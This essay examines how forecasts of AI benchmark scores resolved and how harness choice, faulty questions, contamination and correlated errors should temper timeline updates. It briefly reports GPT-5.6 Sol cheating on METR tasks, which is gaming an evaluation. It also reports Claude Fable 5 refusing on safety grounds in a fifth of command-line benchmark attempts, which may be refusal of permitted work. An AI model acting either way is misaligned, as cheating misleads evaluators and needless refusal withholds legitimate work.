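Release date is also poorly suited to testing timeline models, because it gives the same predicted score whether a forecaster assumes effective compute grows 3.6 or 10.7 times a year. The more relevant error is the 10.5 points for compute through PC-1, or about 0.4 logits near the middle of the curve.

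### The forecasts for January 2026

For their real forecasts, published in early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo, then Elo to predict benchmark scores, because the compute of most leading models was undisclosed. They chose Elo over PC-1 because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating, but not all had the benchmark results needed to calculate PC-1.

They chose three benchmarks that test models on tasks that take many steps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from GitHub, Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts. They ran 17 models on the first two with a simple harness that gave them a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and allowed at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For RE-Bench, they used eight scores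 from METR.

Scores depended heavily on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple harness and 62% with the best public one, so the researchers made separate forecasts for simple harnesses and for the best available.

| Benchmark and harness | Forecast for January 2026 | Published score | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
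| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The 80.9% is Claude Opus 4.5's score, a record when Anthropic released the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The Cybench and RE-Bench scores are the best as of the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

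The 76.8% is Claude Opus 4.5's score in the SWE-bench team's own run in February 2026, and the model already existed in January. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the run because the scores were not self-reported by developers. The team gave every model the same prompt and only a command line, if anything a more basic set of tools than Pimpale and colleagues provided. However, Claude Opus 4.5 ran with high reasoning. Pimpale and colleagues did not account for extra inference compute in their simple-harness forecast, and they had warned that this could make their forecasts too conservative.

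Reasoning probably explains some but not all of the 23-point miss, because the data used for the prediction already included o1, a reasoning model. Even the tenth-best model in the February run, the small Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 70%.

The forecasts also overestimated how much the choice of harness would matter, because newer models needed much less help from it. The two SWE-bench forecasts are 33 points apart, but Claude Opus 4.5's two scores differ by only 4.

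The forecasts of when models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified had equally mixed results. With the best harness, the central estimate was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Inside Job (2026), a site that tracks benchmark scores, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. With a simple harness, the estimate was January 2028. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed three models above 96% with the same kind of simple harness as the February run, so models passed 90% at least 16 months earlier than forecast.

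The best-harness forecast was 6 points too high in January, but the record score then jumped by 13 points within a few months, so the forecast was almost exactly right about when the record would reach 90%. Checking a forecast on a single date can make it look more or less accurate than it is.

Scores on RE-Bench also rose faster than expected. The central estimate for matching human experts was December 2026, but the best model had passed that level a year earlier. This was still within the 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is reasonable with only eight data points, but almost any result would have fallen within it.

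### Other forecasts that have resolved

In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores as of the end of 2025. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected AI to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
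| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The second set of starting scores comes from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (AI Digest, 2025) reports that forecasts made after the announcement were generally higher. On FrontierMath, the early forecasts were well below the eventual result and the later ones somewhat above it, so the overall median was nearly perfect partly because these errors cancelled out.

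The survey's medians for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are very close to the best-harness forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues, which were 87% and 66%. The two sets of forecasts missed in the same direction on both benchmarks. Agreement between forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy if the forecasters all looked at the same recent trend. Some survey respondents also thought developers would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would suggest dangerous hacking abilities.

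Respondents could also give 80% intervals. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 81% across the five benchmarks. The average is close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasts, but it is based on only five results. Everyone who forecast Cybench was predicting the same score, so the 130 intervals for it are far from independent checks.

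People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but over a year of benchmark scores the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, did worse on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The record was still below 85% at the end of the year. The project estimates that, overall, the quantities it forecast, which also included revenue and compute, advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

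Their grading of METR's time horizon shows why predictions need to be recorded exactly. The horizon at 80% reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their April 2025 model. But the graph they had published with the scenario contained an error, and the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph.

Some people at the AI Futures Project also entered the AI Digest survey, and they did particularly well on Cybench compared with other respondents. But the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one of them had their worst result on SWE-bench Verified and two others had theirs on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected faster progress than occurred.

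All of these comparisons assume the published score is correct, but that score often depends on who ran the test, which questions it included and how they marked the answers.

### Different harnesses, different scores

The most extreme recent case is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A forecast of 65% would have been about 2 points too high for the first score and 35 points too low for the second.

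Smaller differences are common. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored about 81% to 83% with the harness Anthropic used for its own models. This difference is enough to shrink or reverse GPT-5.5's lead over some Claude models.

A published score may reflect the work of more than one model. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 on the same benchmark, but in 20.9% of attempts Fable 5 refused to continue on safety grounds and Claude Opus 4.8 took over. It is not obvious how a prediction based on Fable 5's compute should account for those attempts.

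Harnesses also change. According to SWE-bench, results from the first and second major versions of its simple harness are not necessarily comparable. The first version read commands from the model's written answers, while the second uses the model's built-in tool calling. In February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness and raised its token limits, and scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI retested key models and shows only the new results by default. Someone who fitted a curve to the old results and tested it on the new ones would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for AI progress.

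The AI Digest survey had the opposite problem on FrontierMath. The starting score of about 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's tests, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored 18.7% at best. On Epoch AI's tests alone, the rise during 2025 was therefore about 5 points larger than respondents would have thought.

### Faulty and changing questions

Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the highest possible score would have been 58%, and the best model's 40.7% at the end of 2025 would have meant that it solved 70% of the problems without errors. The true effect was probably smaller, because a problem can contain an error and still have the right answer in the key.

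In Epoch AI's review of the survey, the reviewer said he had expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% during 2025, and he still thought afterwards that a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. He attributed the overestimate to how he had interpreted the difficulty levels and to giving too much weight to o3's sudden jump. Faulty problems could also have held the score down.

Estimates of the error rate in SWE-bench Verified differ. Epoch AI had estimated it at 5% to 10%. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the others are sound.

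By September 2026 the best models scored above 96%, although no model could have scored much above 84% if those tests rejected every solution. A flawed test may reject some correct solutions and accept others, for instance by requiring a function name that the problem never mentions. A model can pass by guessing what the test requires or by having seen the original solution. An audit of this kind therefore doesn't set a firm ceiling, and a forecast capped at 84% would have been more than 12 points too low.

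For two benchmarks, forecasters predicted scores on a somewhat different test from the one used for the final result. A July 2025 update to OSWorld changed most of its tasks during the forecast period, and about 10% of its tasks rely on live data from the web. The final RE-Bench score in the survey covered only five of the seven problems.

### Marking rules and cheating

Models sometimes pass a task by cheating, and evaluators have to decide how to count this. METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it marked those attempts, as R&D World reports:

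- Counting them as failures, which is METR's normal rule, gave 11.3 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The interval in the middle case is so wide because leaving out the cheating also removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

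The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. By the slope that Whitfill and colleagues used to relate the horizon to effective compute, it corresponds to about three orders of magnitude more compute, which is larger than the gap between the short and long timelines in the first worked example.

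Ordinary marking can also produce misleading scores. In the data that Pimpale and colleagues used for their backtests, Qwen2-72B scored 38% on MATH Level 5, while its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1%. The newer model scored higher on all the other benchmarks except the one for reasoning over long stories. The most likely explanation is that the marking program could not read its MATH answers. Forecasters could not have predicted that score from compute, and they should not try to.

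### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers have entered a model's training data. OpenAI found in an audit that leading models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems during training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Showing that models have seen some questions is easier than measuring how many points they gained from seeing them.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the gain for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. They compared scores on it with scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems that every model in the sample could have seen. Only models released after the competition could have trained on its questions. They fitted

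logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after the competition, otherwise 0)

If the later models had benefited from leaked questions, γ should be positive. With 90 models, it was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

That result is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out contamination. A p-value of 0.15 means the estimate is about 1.4 standard errors above zero, so the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate. Zhang and colleagues accept that there could be a modest effect. The test is also indirect, because better training in long reasoning could raise AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores and produce a positive γ without any contamination.

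Another approach is to test models on questions written after their training, as SWE-rebench does with recent GitHub issues. In its January 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 43.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 52.9%, according to figures collected in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*. In the February run of SWE-bench Verified, they scored 76.8% and 75.6%.

Contamination may not explain the whole gap of 23 to 33 points, because the new issues may be harder and the harness may differ. The order of the two models also changes, and extra difficulty alone would not obviously favour the newer one. But the test seems to have had only 48 problems, since the published shares of problems solved at least once in five attempts are all multiples of 1/48. At a score of around 50%, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 7 points.

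There is good evidence that models have seen some benchmark questions, but none of these tests reliably shows how many points to subtract from a model's score.

### Which errors add spread and which add bias

Some of these errors scatter scores in both directions, while others push them one way. The average squared error is the sum of the two effects:

RMSE² = bias² + spread²

For the survey's four benchmarks with percentage scores, the RMSE is about 12.3 points. The predictions were 6.6 points too low on average (the bias), and the standard deviation of the misses around that average was 10.5 points (the spread). With only four misses, the standard error of the bias is about 6 points, so the bias could easily be due to chance.

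The clearest source of spread is the limited number of questions in a benchmark. At a score of about 80%, this produces a standard error of 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, and about 6 points on Cybench, which has 40 tasks.

Faults in a benchmark bias a forecast mostly when they change after the forecaster fits the curve or affect new models differently from old ones. A constant fault does less harm because the fitted curve can already reflect it. For example, if 10% of the answer keys are wrong both when the forecaster fits the curve and when the new score comes out, the curve can already level off near 90%.

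| Difference between the fitted data and the new score | Effect on the new score compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| Random choice of a small number of questions | More spread |
| Unrelated harness differences between developers | More spread |
| Better harness or more inference compute | Higher |
| Evaluators repair faulty questions | Higher |
| More questions leak into training data | Higher |
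| Faulty questions become a larger share of the ones left to solve | Lower, if the fitted ceiling was too high |
| Models cheat more often, and evaluators count this as failure | Lower, if they could have solved some of the tasks honestly |

Averaging over several benchmarks does not remove a bias they share. Upward biases can easily occur together, because a developer that wants a high score can choose a favourable harness, allow more reasoning and train on similar problems. The forecaster can remove some of this bias by fixing the benchmark version, harness, token budget and marking rule in advance. Leaked questions are harder to deal with, because the model being tested has already been trained on them.

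## How errors in the mapping change a likelihood ratio

Score predictions have often missed by 10 to 20 percentage points. A forecaster who ignores errors of that size can mistake an ordinary score for overwhelming evidence about timelines, and a bias in the mapping can make the evidence favour the wrong hypothesis.

### The likelihood of a dated score

A timeline hypothesis usually allows a range of values for a model's effective compute on a given date, and the mapping from compute to score is uncertain too. The likelihood has to take both into account:

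P(score | H) = ∫∫ P(score | E, θ) × p(E | H) × p(θ) dE dθ

H is the hypothesis and E is the tested model's effective compute on the date of the score. θ (theta) is everything uncertain about the mapping, such as how much capability each order of magnitude adds, how difficult the benchmark is and how much the harness helps. The double integral averages the probability of the observed score over every combination of E and θ, weighting each combination by how plausible it was before the score came out.

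Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, use the same kind of average to compare climate models. A general model has many specific versions with different parameter values, and its likelihood is the average of their likelihoods. Similarly, a timeline hypothesis gets little credit if it fits a score well under one mapping but badly under most other plausible mappings.

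In an invented example, the leading model in August 2026 has an ECI of 161. Over the next nine months, effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude under short timelines and by 0.5 under long timelines. If each order of magnitude adds 10 ECI points, the leading model in May 2027 should have an ECI of 172 under short timelines and 166 under long ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.15, the expected scores are 57% and 35%. The leading model in May 2027 scores 55%, which is the expected score for an ECI of 171.3.

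Suppose the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution on the ECI scale, with the same overall standard deviation s under both hypotheses. The ratio of short to long timelines is then

likelihood ratio = exp(6 × (171.34 − 169) / s²)

where 6 is the gap between the two predictions and 169 is the midpoint between them. A result above the midpoint favours short timelines and a result below it favours long ones, while s determines how strongly.

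The combined size of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the forecaster's prediction of the model's ECI has an error of 4 points, and scores on this benchmark scatter by 3 points, then s is √(16 + 9) = 5.

### Wide errors and biased ones

The table shows the effect of s on someone who had put short timelines at 25%.

| Error s, in ECI points | Likelihood ratio, short to long | Probability of short timelines afterwards |
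|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 92% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 37% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 29% |

Assuming an error of 2 ECI points is too optimistic for most single benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that scores typically scatter by 10 percentage points in the middle of the curve, which corresponds to 2.7 ECI points on this benchmark. That would limit the ratio to about 7 even if the forecaster predicted the model's ECI perfectly. Forecasts that have already resolved suggest errors of roughly 3 to 7 ECI points. The AI Digest survey's typical miss of 12 percentage points corresponds to about 3 ECI points here, and the miss of 23 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified corresponds to about 7. Errors of 3 and 7 ECI points give ratios of 4.8 and 1.3.

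The shape of the error distribution matters most when a score is surprising. If the model had scored 90%, equivalent to an ECI of 184.6, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points would give a ratio of about 16 billion in favour of short timelines. But that score would be more than six standard deviations above what short timelines predict, so the most likely explanation would be that the mapping is wrong. Student's t distribution gives large errors more probability than the normal distribution. With three degrees of freedom and the same scale of 2 points, it gives a ratio of about 4 for a score of 90% and 11 for a score of 55%. Heavier tails are also reasonable because the forecaster doesn't know the exact value of s.

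Bias can change which timeline a result favors. Suppose the developer used a better harness than the one behind the fitted curve, and it added the equivalent of 3 ECI points. Subtracting them gives 168.3, just below the midpoint between the two predictions. With an error of 2 points, this correction changes the likelihood ratio from 33 to 1 for short timelines to 2.7 to 1 for long timelines. With an error of 5 points, the ratio changes only from 1.75 to 1 for short timelines to 1.2 to 1 for long ones.

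Forecasters often don't know whether a correction is necessary. If there is a 50% chance that the harness added 3 points and a 50% chance that it added nothing, the overall ratio with an error of 2 points is 2.1 for short timelines. The formula averages the likelihoods under each hypothesis before dividing one by the other. Averaging the two separate ratios would wrongly give about 17. Under long timelines, a result of 171.3 would be very surprising without the harness effect but not with it, so the possibility of an effect removes most of the evidence for short timelines.

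### Several benchmarks with a shared error

Steele and Werndl explain that likelihood ratios can be multiplied together when the pieces of evidence are independent. Developers often publish many scores at once, and those scores may not be independent.

Suppose the model takes five benchmarks like the one above and its results average out at an ECI of 171.3. Each benchmark alone has an error of 5 points and would give a ratio of 1.75 at that result. Multiplying five of those gives 16.5. But the 4-point error in predicting the model's ECI is the same for all five benchmarks. If the developer's training methods were better than expected, all five scores will be higher than expected. Only the separate 3-point errors average out, so

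s² = 4² + 3²/5 = 17.8

and the ratio is 2.2. The five benchmarks are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of them would give a ratio of only 2.4, because the shared error would remain.

Real benchmarks overlap a lot. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured the "effective dimensionality" of groups of benchmarks, which equals 1 if all the differences between models lie along one axis and rises towards the number of benchmarks as the differences spread evenly over more axes. For the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, it was 1.7. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

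These results describe scores, but the likelihood ratio depends on errors. Two benchmarks could correlate almost perfectly because both measure capability very accurately, in which case neither has much separate error. The correlations do show that a second benchmark often adds little information about a model's capability. A second benchmark also adds no information about the error in predicting that capability from compute.

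To estimate how much error two benchmarks share, a forecaster should subtract the predicted score from each actual score and correlate the differences. Correlating the raw scores would mislead, because newer models do better on nearly everything. For this reason, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusts for release date before examining whether benchmarks measure the same thing. The correlation also depends on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH and MuSR scores across all the models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Forecasters should therefore estimate errors at the frontier from frontier models where possible.

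Benchmarks can also share faulty questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that reasoning errors in GSM8K and wrong answers in MMLU-Pro's key reappear in later benchmarks built from those two. Sometimes one mistake appears in many variants of a question. A forecaster who treats a benchmark and those built from it as separate evidence counts the same mistakes more than once.

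### Scores near the ceiling

Near the top of the curve, small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. On the invented benchmark, going from 50% to 52% takes about half an ECI point, while going from 97% to 99% takes 7.5 points.

Suppose the hypotheses predicted ECIs of 200 and 194 instead of 172 and 166, and the error was still 5 points. A score of 97% would favour long timelines by 2.5 to 1, and a score of 99% would favour short timelines by 2.4 to 1. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a difference of four correct answers would change which hypothesis the evidence supports.

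Faulty questions can easily account for four mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 benchmarks on which leading models already did very well. They gave the questions to several models and checked by hand every question that any model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, over half of the apparent failures came from faulty questions or answer keys.

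Lowering the ceiling by the number of faulty questions would overcorrect, as it would have on SWE-bench Verified. Vendrow and colleagues found that on four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was larger than the share leading models reportedly got wrong.

On a small benchmark, a single question can change the corresponding ECI by several points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 of the hardest problems in FrontierMath and removed 7, leaving 43. With 43 questions and a slope of 0.15, going from 41 correct answers to 42 raises the corresponding ECI by 4.8 points, and a perfect score corresponds to no finite ECI. Epoch AI had already found faults in two problems in the old version in January 2026. After it fixed the marking of one and the wording of the other, GPT-5.2 Pro got both right, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath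 Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

The noise term in the ECI handles part of this problem. Converted from percentage points into ECI points, the scatter is approximately

2σ_b / (slope × √(μ(1 − μ)))

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise level. With σ_b at 0.1, this is 2.7 ECI points at 50%, 7.8 at 97% and 13 at 99%. Scores scatter less near the ceiling, but the curve flattens even faster, so each score becomes a less precise measurement of capability. Epoch AI also treats a perfect score as 99.9% to keep the calculation finite. On the invented benchmark that corresponds to an ECI of 216, a number that depends entirely on the cut-off. A forecaster who has a choice should use a benchmark whose expected scores are closer to 50%.

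### Using the same data twice

In the invented case, the forecaster set both hypotheses to start from an ECI of 161 in August 2026, to match the leading model at that time. If that model's ECI had been 155, both would have started from 155, so benchmark scores from August can't favour either hypothesis. The AI Futures Model uses a similar calibration.

Only later scores can distinguish the two timeline models, whose predictions diverge by 8 ECI points a year. With an error of 5 points, a score that exactly matches the short-timelines prediction gives a likelihood ratio of 1.08 after three months and 2.1 after nine. After two years the ratio would be about 170, but the error would probably have grown by then, because it is harder to predict further ahead. If the error had doubled to 10 points, the ratio would be only 3.6.

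Steele and Werndl argue, against many climate scientists, that data used to calibrate a model can also count as evidence for it, at least for anyone who compares models by their likelihoods. They discuss a study by Harvey and Kaufmann that compared climate models containing only human influences on temperature with models that also contained natural ones. The study used past temperatures to estimate how much aerosols, small particles in the atmosphere, cool the planet. All the models that fitted best were in the group with natural influences, so the same temperatures that calibrated the aerosol effect also favoured that group.

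Something similar can happen with timelines. Suppose one hypothesis reproduces today's ECI only if algorithms have been improving 16x a year, while another requires 6x. If the forecaster gave those rates prior probabilities of 15% and 40%, today's ECI favours the second hypothesis by 40/15, or about 2.7 to 1, even though both fit perfectly after calibration. When both hypotheses require equally plausible rates, as in the invented case, the ratio is 1.

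It is a mistake to update on the same evidence twice. In an example from Steele and Werndl, a detective finds an earring and some strands of hair at a crime scene and concludes that a rich visitor is the most likely killer. The detective can't then use the earring to become more confident. A forecaster makes this mistake by updating on a model's ECI and then on one of the scores that went into it. In the invented case, that would raise the likelihood ratio from 1.75 to 3.1. *Error and Inference* (2011) gives the general rule that a Bayesian analysis should use the data once, to update every unknown quantity together.

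The mistake is hard to avoid when the evidence is already in the prior. Someone who formed a view on timelines in 2026 had probably seen that year's benchmark results. To use those results as evidence, this person would have to work out what they would have believed before seeing the results.

A related shortcut is to fit the mapping and then treat the best-fitting values as exact. *Rejoinder* (2008), part of a debate among statisticians about checking models, notes that this kind of check uses the data twice and ignores the uncertainty in the estimates. In the invented case, the second mistake alone raises the ratio from 1.75 to 4.8, because leaving out the 4-point error in the predicted ECI reduces s from 5 to 3.

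### Striking results and crossed thresholds

The calculation so far assumes that the forecaster would have used the score whatever it was. In practice, people hear about the most impressive results and forget the ordinary ones.

Suppose the model in the invented case took 20 similar benchmarks, and the 55% is the result that implies the highest ECI. The largest of 20 normal errors averages 1.87 standard deviations above zero, which is 5.6 ECI points for a separate error of 3. The highest implied ECI should therefore be about 171.6 under long timelines, almost exactly what the forecaster saw, and 177.6 under short timelines. As the highest of 20 results, the 55% favours long timelines by almost 3 to 1, but it would have favoured short timelines by 1.75 to 1 if the forecaster had picked that benchmark in advance.

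A sceptic who collects only disappointing results makes the same mistake in the other direction. In both cases, the forecaster has to know how many results were available.

Sometimes we know only that a model crossed a threshold between two dates. The likelihood is then the probability that no model had crossed it by the first date and one had by the second. In the invented case, suppose no model had reached 50% by February 2027 but one had by May. If the two months share the same 5-point error, the likelihood is 29% under short timelines and 8% under long ones, a ratio of 3.4. Treating the crossing as a score of exactly 50% in May would give a ratio of 1.3, because that ignores the chance that the model scored well above 50%. If the actual score is available, the forecaster should use it instead.

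A threshold that no model has crossed is also evidence. If every model had still been below 50% in May, that would have favoured long timelines by 2.3 to 1. This kind of evidence is easy to overlook because developers rarely announce it.

Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) includes both kinds. In January 2026, the blog's author listed ten tasks, giving five about an 80% chance that AI could do them by the end of the year and the other five about a 20% chance. In August, the author judged that AI had done, or probably could do, three of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon-like game as well as a ten-year-old, making a simple visual novel and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the harder tasks, writing a paper for a top mathematics journal, was ambiguous. Nobody had shown AI organising a 100-guest wedding.

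The author had the impression that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the count alone gives little support for this. The written probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly, which is close to the actual three or four. The author also chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. The author did not automatically raise the probability of more extreme milestones.

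### Allowing for a wrong mapping

Averaging over rival mappings is one way to reduce overconfidence. In the invented case, each order of magnitude of effective compute adds 10 ECI points. The AI Futures calibration gave 12.8 points if algorithms improve 3x a year and 7.9 if they improve 16x a year. The table changes only this slope and keeps effective compute under each hypothesis fixed.

| ECI points per order of magnitude | ECI under short timelines | ECI under long timelines | Ratio with an error of 2 | Ratio with an error of 5 |
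|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 | 175.1 | 167.4 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 7.9 | 169.7 | 165.0 | 117 | 2.1 |
| Both, equally weighted | | | 5.9 | 1.4 |

With the steeper slope, the result lies almost halfway between the two predictions, so it barely favours either. With the shallower slope, it is above both predictions and much further from the long-timelines prediction than from the short-timelines one. As with the uncertain harness, the last row averages the likelihoods before dividing them.

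The average can only include mappings that someone has thought of. Both of these are straight lines, so if the real relation is curved, they could be wrong in the same direction. The weights are also a judgement, and putting 90% on either slope would change the answer a good deal.

Statisticians who work with computer simulations have a more general method. In Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, the method adds a term for the difference between the simulation and reality. Applied to the ECI, it would look like this:

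ECI = f(E, θ) + δ(E) + noise

Here f is the forecaster's mapping, such as a straight line in log effective compute. The discrepancy δ is an unknown smooth function that describes the error that remains in the mapping even with the best parameter values.

*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) gives a simple example of what happens when a fit doesn't allow for error in the model. A machine converts effort x into work. Without friction it would produce 0.65x, but friction reduces this to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). An analyst who doesn't know about the friction fits a straight line to measurements with x between 0.1 and 4. With 11 measurements, the estimated efficiency is 0.562, about three standard errors below the true 0.65. With 91 measurements it is 0.571, more than six standard errors below, so the extra data make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. With unlimited data the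 estimate would settle at 0.565. At an effort of 6, the line would then predict 3.4 units of work, but the machine actually produces 3.0.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this machine. When they added a general discrepancy term, their predictions within the range of the data were correct, but the estimate of the efficiency became much less precise and still missed the true value. They recovered the true value only after adding realistic assumptions about the discrepancy, such as that it starts at zero when effort is zero and becomes more negative as effort increases.

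The data can't separate the parameters from the discrepancy, δ, because for any efficiency the analyst proposes, some δ makes the fit perfect. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that, in the standard version of the method, the analyst's initial assumptions about δ can therefore keep influencing the estimated parameters no matter how much data is collected. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for prediction.

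A discrepancy term should therefore work fairly well for predicting the score of a model whose compute is within the range of existing models. Timeline tests usually need models beyond that range, where the data don't measure δ directly. In the invented case, combining a discrepancy of 4.6 ECI points with an error of 2 gives a total error of 5 and lowers the ratio from 33 to 1.75, but the forecaster has to choose the 4.6. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan knew which way the machine's curve would bend because they knew about friction, whereas forecasters still disagree about whether capability will accelerate or flatten as effective compute grows.

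### Measuring the error in advance

The forecaster can estimate s more empirically from predictions of scores that were not used to fit the mapping. A backtest like the one by Pimpale and colleagues can provide these, but it should test predictions nine months ahead, because errors from two-month predictions would make a nine-month prediction look too accurate. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, find some support for holding data back in cross-validation, a standard method that repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

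It is hard to estimate s because there are few past errors to learn from. If four independent, unbiased predictions missed by a typical 5 ECI points, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 3 to 14. In the invented case, those values give likelihood ratios of 4.8 and 1.07. Testing the same model on twenty benchmarks doesn't solve this, because all twenty predictions share the error in predicting that model's capability. Past errors can also understate future ones if developers change how they train models, as they did when they began training them to reason.

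Writing predictions down in advance helps with the selection problems. Before a model comes out, the forecaster can fix the test conditions, list which benchmarks will count, and record the probability of each range of scores under both hypotheses. When the score appears, the forecaster looks up its probability under each hypothesis and divides one by the other. This rules out choosing the most striking benchmark afterwards or widening the error after an awkward result. It can't correct a bad mapping or stop developers from choosing which scores to publish.

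### An informal update on GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt published a much less formal update after OpenAI released GPT-5. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was plausible, perhaps with a METR time horizon of eight hours by the time he wrote. Progress was faster than usual, but not that fast. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024, and he thought a single jump with o3 might explain the difference. He then worked backwards from 2029. He gave AI about a 25% chance of completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the horizon to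 double every 96 days. Even then, he expected a substantial gap between that and full automation.

If we treat the change from 25% to 15% entirely as a response to new evidence, it implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 to 1 against automation by 2029. That size is reasonable, since a single score in the invented case gives a ratio of 1.75 with an error of 5 points. But Greenblatt did not say how probable the results of 2025 were under fast and slow progress, so readers can't tell how much each observation contributed. METR's measurements also overlap with his own impressions of AI's programming ability, so multiplying separate ratios for them would overstate the evidence.

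One reader asked whether he was reacting too strongly to a single model. OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, rather than release the most capable one. This possibility adds uncertainty about E in the likelihood formula. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a modest result from it is weaker evidence about what a larger run could achieve.

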